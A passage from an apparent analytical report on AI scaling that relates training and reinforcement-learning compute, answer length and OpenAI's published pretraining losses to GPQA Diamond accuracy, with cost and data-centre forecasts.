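A ninefold equivalent therefore implies a slope of about 22 points, nearly twice that of Epoch AI's line through many developers' models. The comparison is approximate, since the ninefold estimate is for o1 rather than o1-preview, and the baseline was the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. But one would expect a steep slope for a single developer's successive models, because the fit also attributes gains from better methods to compute. Epoch AI warns that ignoring other algorithmic progress could make its estimate too low. With methods held fixed, the equivalent is more likely to be in the tens.

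The estimate also assumes that o1 was built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. The same assumption is shakier for o3, which may have been built on GPT-4.1. An error that affected every compute figure by the same factor would cancel in the ratio, but an error in GPT-4o's figure alone would not. DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 are better documented, but DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1, so the baseline had already learned from a reasoning model.

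Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a second estimate, if the newer model is essentially the older one with reasoning training. Across several benchmarks, Epoch AI found equivalents between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's equivalent was four times as large on a mock AIME, an American mathematics competition, as on GPQA Diamond. On about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, reasoning models did no better on average than their non-reasoning counterparts.

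*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't really count as an efficiency gain. The objection is a strong one, because no single amount of extra pretraining would reproduce both o1's large gains in mathematics and its almost complete lack of gains in editing text. The ninefold figure is still meaningful for GPQA Diamond alone, where it expresses a 21-point gain in terms of pretraining compute.

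### Answer length and effort settings

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which helps separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. Epoch AI divided the compute equivalents with extended thinking by the compute equivalent without it and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Because the two gains multiply, a total gain of 10 would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each.

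Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain attributed to training comes from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplies its output by another 10 to 20. In total, it may write 20 to 60 times as many tokens per question as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the user pays for them each time.

Many developers now let users choose an effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons. More effort usually helps, as it did for nine of the ten models that Vals AI tested with thinking on and off. But models near the top of GPQA Diamond have almost no room to improve. In Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on the xhigh setting and 96.1% on max, a difference of less than half a question. A plot of this model's accuracy against effort would be flat, but a harder test might still show a large benefit.

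Results like these make it harder to compare models over time. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* points out that inference compute may be substituting for training compute. If a later model matches an earlier one with a tenth of the training compute but writes 20 times as many tokens per answer, its developer has moved some of the compute from training to use. That is still useful progress, but a chart of training compute alone overstates how much compute was saved.

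### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning began as a small addition to pretraining. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of it for R1-Zero, a version of R1, which was 3.75% of the pretraining compute. OpenAI then increased it more than tenfold between o1 and o3. To predict what such increases achieve, Khatri and colleagues fit an S-curve to the model's success rate as training proceeds:

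$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $C$ is the reinforcement-learning compute so far, and $R_0$ is the success rate at the start. $A$ is the success rate at which the curve levels off, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets the curve's steepness. $R$ is measured on 1,000 mathematics problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the success rate rises too quickly to follow the curve.

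For their best recipe, $B$ was about 2 in one set of runs. The curve then reaches 20% of its total gain at half of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$. Going from 20% to 80% takes four times as much compute, compared with about 11,000 times as much on the earlier example of an S-curve for pretraining. The comparison is loose, because one curve follows a single run and the other compares finished models, but it shows how quickly a reinforcement-learning run can get most of its possible gain.

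The main test used a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The curve predicted a limit of 64.5%, and the success rate levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data predicted an eventual success rate of 100%. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment gave limits within about two points of each other. The researchers also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, and predicted its progress from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

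These forecasts are accurate, but each covers less than a threefold increase in compute. They are also for new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Accuracy on AIME problems rose along with the held-out score, but Khatri and colleagues did not forecast accuracy on GPQA Diamond.

The limit $A$ depends on the training recipe. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the fitted limit from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer attempts slowed early progress but also raised the limit. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. A developer whose run has levelled off may therefore gain more from changing the recipe or starting from a better pretrained model than from continuing to train.

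Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, so those steps couldn't show which would fit later results better. After step 200, a version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were also more accurate for mathematics than for coding and planning.

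GPQA Diamond tests subjects that this training did not cover. Another version of the Qwen model, trained on a larger model's worked solutions to mathematics problems without any reinforcement learning, scored higher on GPQA Diamond than the versions trained by reinforcement learning. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's science score will rise with its mathematics score.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

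Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it use existing ones more often. If it mostly does the latter, pretraining limits what it can achieve. Researchers can investigate this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once. Suppose a model finds a useful strategy once in 10,000 attempts. It has only about a 10% chance of using that strategy at least once in 1,024 attempts, so the strategy will usually seem absent. If training raises the rate to one in 100, the strategy will almost certainly appear and may look new.

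Cheng and colleagues found that after Qwen was trained on mathematics, the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% on a puzzle task called BoxNet. On the 2024 AIME problems, that share fell, even though single attempts succeeded more often. They also classified the strategies in the model's answers to 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model.

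Their theory explains these results as a shift in probability among strategies the model already has, which can reveal rare strategies or suppress useful ones. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy was absent before training, so the 12.7% is inconclusive. GPQA Diamond can't resolve the question either, because a model that guesses at random among four options will get about 99% of the questions right at least once in 16 attempts.

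### Ord's argument from OpenAI's charts

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in October 2025 that raising accuracy through reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot accuracy on AIME against reinforcement-learning compute and against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the logarithmic compute axes, but Ord reads each as covering a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning, or about 30 and 16.5 points per tenfold increase. A chart from the launch of o3 shows a similar slope for reinforcement learning, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

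Half the slope means much more than twice the compute. If inference compute has a slope of $s$, a gain of $g$ points requires multiplying it by 10<sup>$g/s$</sup>. For reinforcement learning, with a slope of $s/2$, the factor is

$$10^{g/(s/2)} = \left(10^{g/s}\right)^2$$

so a developer has to square the factor. With slopes of 30 and 15 points:

| Gain in accuracy | Increase in inference compute | Increase in reinforcement-learning compute |
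|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 15 points | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 30 points | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 60 points | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

Ord argues that developers could afford such increases only because they started from so little. If reinforcement learning takes $r$ times as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in it multiplies total training compute by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}$$

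The total grows by 9% when $r$ is 0.01, by about a third at R1-Zero's 3.75%, and 5.5-fold when reinforcement learning already takes as much compute as pretraining. Ord infers that xAI had reached about this last point by July 2025, based on a chart it showed at the launch of Grok 4. He argues that developers have nearly exhausted the gains that add little to total compute, and that most further improvement will have to come from longer answers.

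The two kinds of compute are not equally expensive to increase, however, because a developer pays for training once and for longer answers on every use. Let $P$ be the pretraining compute and $I$ the inference compute over the model's lifetime. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds $9rP$, while the equivalent 3.2-fold increase in answer length adds about $2.2I$. Training is therefore cheaper when

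$$I > 4.2\,rP$$

At $r = 1$, reinforcement learning is the better use of compute only if lifetime inference exceeds about four times the pretraining compute. At R1-Zero's share, the threshold is 16% of the pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning can therefore be the better choice for a heavily used model, even if Ord's slopes are exactly right.

The slopes are uncertain because they come from charts without numbers, for one developer and one type of mathematics test. They are also hard to separate, since reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long answers well, and answers tend to lengthen during training. Some of the gain on the training chart may therefore come from extra inference compute, which would make the slope for training alone even lower. But the inference slope may also be steep partly because of training.

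A straight line can also mislead outside the measured range. The curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted would nearly reach their limits within two tenfold increases in compute, while OpenAI's results keep rising for four. OpenAI must have either used a recipe with a much slower rise or changed the problems, the recipe or the underlying model during the series. If it made such changes, the slope describes a series of improvements rather than one process that a developer can simply extend. The next tenfold increase could bring a larger gain than Ord expects if the recipe improves, or a smaller one if the run is close to its limit.

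On difficult competition mathematics, Epoch AI's slope for pretraining is 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, about the same as Ord's figure for reinforcement learning. Half the inference slope is therefore not necessarily low compared with pretraining, although the tests differ and the match may be a coincidence.

Ord's only evidence from GPQA Diamond is a comparison of o3 and GPT-5. He reads OpenAI's charts as showing that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. He would expect this if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning, but the tenfold figure is his guess, so the result is consistent with his rule but doesn't test it. GPT-5 may also have had a better pretrained model or better data.

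### Counting compute after pretraining

Training compute should include reinforcement learning, which the usual formula, $6ND$, leaves out. Writing an attempt takes two operations per active parameter and token, and learning from it takes about six more. If training uses every attempt once, the total is

$$C_{\text{total}} \approx 6ND + 8NT_{\text{RL}}$$

where $T_{\text{RL}}$ is the number of tokens in all the attempts. The count should include attempts that the developer discards, since producing them also takes compute.

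Estimates from chip time need a different correction. In their 80-chip runs, Khatri and colleagues used 64 chips to write attempts and 16 to train on them. By the formula, writing takes a quarter of the operations, but it used four fifths of the chips. If the 16 training chips run at 40% of peak speed, the average over all 80 is about 11%. Assuming 40% for all 80 chips would overestimate the reinforcement-learning compute almost fourfold.

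Inference compute should be reported separately from training compute, because the same trained model can produce both short and long answers. A useful record would give a model's pretraining compute, its reinforcement-learning compute and the average number of tokens per answer at the setting that produced the score. A single compute total would hide the difference between compute used once, during training, and compute used again for every question.

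If GPT-4o and o1-preview share a pretrained model, as Epoch AI supposes, a plot of accuracy against pretraining compute alone would show them 21 points apart at almost the same compute. The plot would also misplace GPT-5, because OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The effect of reasoning models on a fitted slope depends on how much pretraining compute they used. If their share of the models on the chart rises by 25 percentage points with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and reasoning raises each one's score by 21 points, they add about five points to the slope. If they are concentrated among models with less pretraining compute, they reduce the slope.

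Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of capability began to rise faster at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. A line fitted to older models would miss this change. The paper cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. GPQA Diamond answers are easy to check because each is a single letter. On such a test, the effect of pretraining compute is clearest among models with the same reasoning training and similar answer lengths, but few developers publish enough information to make that comparison.

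## Developers' records: what the largest training runs achieved

Frontier training runs occupy tens of thousands of chips for months and aren't controlled experiments. Each run shows what one recipe achieved with one compute budget, so it can cast doubt on a trend but can't establish one. Some of these runs probably used far more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the comparisons so far with published parameter and token counts.

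### GPT-4.5 and the 12-point slope

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at that point, which had no reasoning training. OpenAI reported a score of 71.4% on GPQA at launch, compared with 53.6% for GPT-4o, a gain of 17.8 points. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o was 49%, but OpenAI tested both models itself, so differences between its setup and Epoch AI's should mostly cancel out in the gain.

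OpenAI has never published the training compute of either model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from autumn 2025, describes earlier GPT generations as growing roughly a hundredfold at each step. Half a step would then be tenfold, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The article also names xAI as the only company that might by then have completed a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If that is right, the figure of 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5 is several times too high.

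The slope implied by the 17.8 points depends on how much more compute GPT-4.5 used than GPT-4o:

| GPT-4.5's compute relative to GPT-4o's | Implied slope (points per tenfold increase) |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 25 |
| 10-fold | 18 |
| 30-fold | 12 |
| 100-fold | 9 |

GPT-4.5 falls below Epoch AI's line only if it used more than about 30 times as much compute as GPT-4o. If GPT-4o used at least as much as GPT-4, that means more than 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is possible but near the top of the plausible range. Some of the gain presumably came from nine months of improvements in data and post-training, so the effect of compute alone was smaller. The result gives no sign that a much larger pretraining run had stopped improving accuracy on this benchmark.

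Many people still considered GPT-4.5 a disappointment. News outlets had already declared the end of scaling in late 2024, and the model seemed to confirm it. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", a nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 did score higher than that smaller model on GPQA Diamond's science questions, where Anthropic had claimed 65%.

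Five months before GPT-4.5, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview had reached the same GPQA score, 70% in Epoch AI's tests, probably with little extra training compute. Its longer answers made it more expensive to use, but another model like GPT-4.5 would still have been hard to justify as an investment, even if GPT-4.5's score fit the trend.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's tests. This was higher than GPT-4.5's score, though Epoch AI believes GPT-5 took less pretraining compute, according to Transformer. The comparison suggests that a model's pretraining compute is now a poor guide to its score, but not that pretraining compute had become useless, since GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 isn't.

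The most concrete reason for the smaller run is a shortage of chips. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as good, so a run a hundred times larger would take

$$\frac{25{,}000 \times 100}{3} \approx 830{,}000$$

OpenAI had about 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4's compute, as estimated by Epoch AI, would be 2.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Even a run half that size would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The company also needed chips to serve users, which took 44% of its compute by one estimate, and to run experiments to improve training methods.

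Location was also a constraint, because training is most efficient when all the chips are in one place. Transformer reports that only xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis was thought to be large enough for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Reasoning training offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something better by the summer. Costs and deadlines explain OpenAI's choice well, so the choice is weak evidence of what a larger run would have achieved.

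### Grok 4 and the problem of the ceiling

xAI went the other way and trained Grok 4 on a very large budget. Some people put it at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a claim that Transformer calls dubious, and others closer to 10<sup>26</sup>. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks xAI "tried to brute force their way to a result" because good algorithms are harder to come by than money. Observers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5.

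Grok 4 scored 87.0% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests, 2.5 points more than GPT-5, or about five questions. The test had little room left for higher scores, even with much more compute. Suppose that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute as GPT-5 and that its methods were equally good. A straight line with Epoch AI's slope would then predict a lead of 12 points. An S-curve with a ceiling of 96% and log-odds that rise by 0.69 per tenfold increase in compute would predict a lead of only about five points, from GPT-5's 84.5% to 89.7%. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so a lead of 2.5 points is compatible with the S-curve's prediction. Lohn may well be right about xAI's methods, but GPQA Diamond can't confirm it.

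### OpenAI's published losses

Benchmark scores reflect both pretraining and everything done afterwards. A developer can avoid this by measuring the loss of the base model, which is the model just after pretraining, but the large companies used to keep those losses secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published a series of them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The series starts with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

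Pachocki calls the losses log-perplexities because perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss. A perplexity of 2.5 means that the model's prediction of the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
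| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |

The test text is OpenAI's own code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot held out of training. Code is repetitive and follows strict rules, so these losses are far below the 1.94 that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives for Chinchilla on ordinary text, and the two cannot be meaningfully compared.

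Pachocki's case for this measure starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A program that gives the correct token a probability $p$ can store that token in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. At GPT-4's loss, OpenAI's code would take 1.31 bits per token to store, and at a loss of 0.76 it would take 1.10. In his view, pretraining builds a very good compressor, and post-training draws out abilities that the compressor already has. He expects loss to stay informative after benchmarks stop being informative, as GPT-3-era benchmarks did around the time of GPT-4.

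Pachocki's most striking evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and when it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76, that model began solving long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He wants developers to agree on limits tied to loss and other measures.

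The loss fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI systems automating the work, although these systems had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He doesn't separate research from compute, so his account doesn't show how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

### Flat loss, rising accuracy

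The newsletter thezvi notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for the larger GPT-4.5, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

GPQA Diamond scores rose by more than 50 points in those flat years. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-4 scored 33%, GPT-4o 49%, o1-preview 70% and GPT-5 84.5%. If accuracy depended only on loss, and these models' losses were all close to GPT-4's, their scores would have been about the same.

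Reasoning training and longer answers can account for the last two steps, but not for the 16-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model. Better post-training may explain that gain, or GPT-4o may have learned more science during pretraining without getting better at predicting OpenAI's code. Lourie and colleagues found a similar mismatch between accuracy and loss on code in small models.

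Scores on broader measures also rose while the loss barely changed. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 brought significant improvements in general intelligence, handling of long documents, tool use and vision. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's score rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 eleven months later. Epoch AI puts the gain for non-reasoning models at only 6 points a year, which supports the view that reasoning drove much of the progress.

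In 2026 the pattern reversed, and the loss fell fastest when the best GPQA Diamond scores were already close to the ceiling and had almost no room to rise. A plot of accuracy against loss for OpenAI's successive models would be nearly vertical until late 2025 and nearly horizontal afterwards. Neither part would give a usable estimate of how accuracy depends on loss.

### Tokenizers and the choice of test text

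Part of the flat stretch may be a measurement artifact. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, which has a larger vocabulary. Thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Each token is then harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well.

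Suppose that a file takes 3,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 2,850 with the new one. At 0.91 per token, the old model's total loss on the file is 2,730. A new model with the same total would have a loss per token of

$$\frac{2{,}730}{2{,}850} \approx 0.96$$

and would look worse by 0.05, a third of the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.76. If the real tokenizers differ by this much and OpenAI made no correction, a new model that appears to match GPT-4 has in fact improved by 0.05. The usual remedy is to divide the total by the number of bytes in the file, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The switch happened in 2024, though, so it can't explain the steep fall two years later.

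Toby Ord, whose estimates for reinforcement learning also relied on OpenAI's charts, worries that the curve's overall shape is a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but concedes that it is possible, noting that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. A small sample alone would be a weak explanation, because every model is tested on the same code. An unusually hard or easy sample should shift all the losses in roughly the same direction, much as an unusual set of 198 questions does for GPQA Diamond scores.

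Measuring the loss on code is a more serious worry. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, the loss on code would fall faster than the loss on other text. Newer models may also have read about programming tools that appear in the snapshot but didn't exist when OpenAI trained the older models. Either would bend the curve downwards without a matching gain in chemistry or physics. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but a second curve measured on scientific text would help rule it out. Pachocki calls code a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and suggests comparing them with modern models on general text instead.

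Other developers have reservations about relying on loss. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's report on a new base model, identifies limits to held-out loss as a guide to performance on tasks. Yandex improved the model's factual knowledge by selecting and augmenting data for particular subjects. With about 3 billion active parameters, the model scored 86.5% on the WikiWebFacts benchmark, compared with 83.2% for a DeepSeek base model with 13 billion. Google DeepMind researchers also object in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that low perplexity doesn't prove accuracy. A model that predicts human writing well will also predict its mistakes.

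Almost everything about OpenAI's models improved between 2022 and 2026, so any measure that improved over the same period will line up with the new abilities. Mathematical results followed the switch to the 0.76 model, but as thezvi objects, this doesn't show that the lower loss caused them. That model may also have had better post-training. A fair test would apply identical post-training to base models with different losses and give them all the same problems. OpenAI could run such a test but hasn't published one.

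### How the unknown floor changes the picture

Converting the losses into compute requires knowing the loss floor, $E$, even if the losses are exactly right. Pachocki says nobody knows its value for this text. He also warns that as models approach the floor, the loss will appear to improve more slowly, while each small improvement will correspond to a larger increase in ability.

Hoffmann and colleagues' law shows how much this matters. If the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.154}$, then going from a loss of $L_1$ to $L_2$ multiplies effective compute by

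$$\left(\frac{L_1-E}{L_2-E}\right)^{1/0.154}$$

Effective compute includes better methods as well as more chips. Pachocki expects future models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so he must think the floor is lower than that. The table uses several values for the floor, and its last column shows the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 converted into GPQA Diamond points at Epoch AI's slope.

| Assumed floor | Gain in effective compute, 0.99 to 0.91 | Gain in effective compute, 0.91 to 0.76 | Equivalent GPQA Diamond points, 0.91 to 0.76 |
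|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 6 |
| 0.3 | 2.2-fold | 6-fold | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 19-fold | 15 |
| 0.6 | 4.5-fold | 74-fold | 22 |
| 0.65 | 5.7-fold | 270-fold | 29 |

The same fall in loss could therefore represent a threefold or a 270-fold gain in effective compute. The exponent comes from models trained on ordinary text, and a different value for code would change every row.

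These figures also test the earlier estimate that compute accounts for a third to a half of the rise on GPQA Diamond from GPT-4's 33% to GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%. Assuming a loss of 0.76 for GPT-6 Astra's base model, better pretraining would account for a third of those 63 points only if the loss floor were about 0.6 or higher, and that third would include gains from better methods as well as more compute. Pretraining compute alone therefore probably accounted for a share near the bottom of the earlier range or below it, at least for OpenAI. The losses might still understate the role of pretraining if OpenAI's models learned science faster than they learned to predict OpenAI's code.

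A plot of loss against compute would settle the matter. OpenAI's chart shows how the loss changed from model to model, but the company didn't publish the compute used for each one. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a drop came from a larger run or better training methods, or whether the loss still follows the power law that fit smaller runs.

### Microsoft's model on the same test

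Outside OpenAI, Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, according to thezvi. OpenAI let Microsoft use its evaluation set, and the two companies use the same tokenizer, so their results are directly comparable. Suleyman says the model is in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Most developers have neither the evaluation set nor the tokenizer, and he suggests that comparisons between them may need to use bits per byte and a different test text.

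The hardware behind MAI-2 Base gives a rough idea of its training compute. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, that gives

$$16{,}000 \times 38 \times 86{,}400 \times (2.5 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.40 \approx 5.3 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

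This estimate is probably too high. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active for each token, so by the $6ND$ formula it would have to have been trained on about 110 trillion tokens to use that much compute, seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Utilisation was more likely well below 40%, which would put the run at or below the 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that Meta used in 2024. Microsoft would then have got more than halfway from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 with at most about twice GPT-4's estimated compute.

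Better methods must explain much of that. Microsoft claims that its pretraining was 4 to 12 times as compute-efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*. At Epoch AI's slope, that advantage would add 7 to 13 points on GPQA Diamond with no additional compute. The wide range suggests that the advantage depends on what the comparison measures. Even a 12-fold advantage is small compared with the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found among models from major developers. As of October 2026, Microsoft was still post-training the model, so there was no finished model whose GPQA Diamond score could be compared with its loss.

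## Forecasts: what further scaling needs and what it may bring

Microsoft trained MAI-2 Base with at most about a tenth of the compute of the largest known run, but developers are building data centres for far larger runs. Whether those runs are worth the money depends partly on how much each further gain costs.

### The cost of one more point

On a line that rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, each additional point takes 10<sup>1/12</sup>, or 1.21, times as much compute. This 21% increase is the same everywhere on the line, so the amount of compute added for each point grows with the size of the run. The table assumes H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed and uses the price that Epoch AI assumed for Mistral Large, €1.90 per chip-hour.

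| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the run | Cost of one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | €13 million | €2.8 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | €130 million | €28 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | €1.3 billion | €280 million |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | €13 billion | €2.8 billion |

Cheaper chips help, but halving the price only buys another 3.6 points for the same money.

The scores alone give no hint of these rising costs. If compute grows by a factor of $g$ every year, accuracy after $t$ years is

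$$A(t) = A(0) + (12 \log_{10} g) \times t$$

This is a straight line in time, because the logarithm turns repeated multiplication into repeated addition.

| Years | Compute at fivefold growth | Points gained | Compute at twofold growth | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8.4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 16.8 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 125 | 25.2 | 8 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 625 | 33.6 | 16 | 14.4 |

A 12-point gain takes 17 months if developers increase their training compute fivefold each year, but 40 months if they only double it. This slowdown would happen even if the relation between compute and accuracy stayed the same.

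Scaling can still be a good investment as costs rise if revenue rises too. A few more points of accuracy may be worth little until a model becomes reliable enough for some job, and then worth a great deal. The slope of accuracy against compute doesn't show where that happens.

### A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and that he didn't expect a new one before 2027. He thought releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years was unrealistic, since that takes tenfold growth a year, but that every three years might be feasible, with about fivefold growth a year.

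Data centres have since grown a lot. Epoch AI measures their capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. The next table shows how long a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take at several sites if it used the whole site at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

| Site | Date | H100 equivalents | Days for 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
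| Colossus 1 | February 2025 | 200,000 | 146 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 760,000 | 38 |
| Colossus 2 | July 2026 (projected) | 1.1 million | 27 |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 (projected) | 3.7 million | 8 |

Using less precise 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times. A separate estimate gives similar results. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month, and expected Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026. At 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per run, Fairwater would need two months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and Colossus 2 would need about one.

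So the chips for such a run exist. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but there may have been larger ones, since most developers don't publish their training compute. A large site isn't necessarily one training cluster, and its owner may prefer to divide it between customers, experiments and smaller runs.

Developers can't make up for a shortage of chips by training for years, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates the longest sensible run from this trade-off. In a simple version, a developer must finish by a fixed date, and each year of delay before starting multiplies the effective compute per day by $e^{r}$. A run of length $T$ then achieves an amount proportional to

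$$T e^{-rT}$$

which is largest when $T = 1/r$. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, $r$ is about 1.4 and the best length is just under nine months. Going from a three-month run to a nine-month one triples the raw compute, but a developer can do that only once.

### Chips and power

Training inputs are growing more slowly than training compute has grown. The last column below shows how many points a year each growth rate would add at Epoch AI's slope, if everything else stayed fixed.

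| Quantity | Yearly growth | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 8.4 |
| Computing capacity of the largest site, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 6.2 |
| Peak 8-bit capacity of all AI chips, year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 5.0 |
| Power of the largest site, since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 4.3 |
| OpenAI's planned power, 2025 to 2030 | 1.7-fold | 2.9 |

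Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips for a while if developers train for longer, use less precise numbers, connect several sites or give training a larger share of their chips, but each of these methods has a limit. Without them, a run's compute can't keep growing fivefold when the largest site grows 3.3-fold. The 3.3-fold figure is uncertain, with simulations by Epoch AI ranging from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

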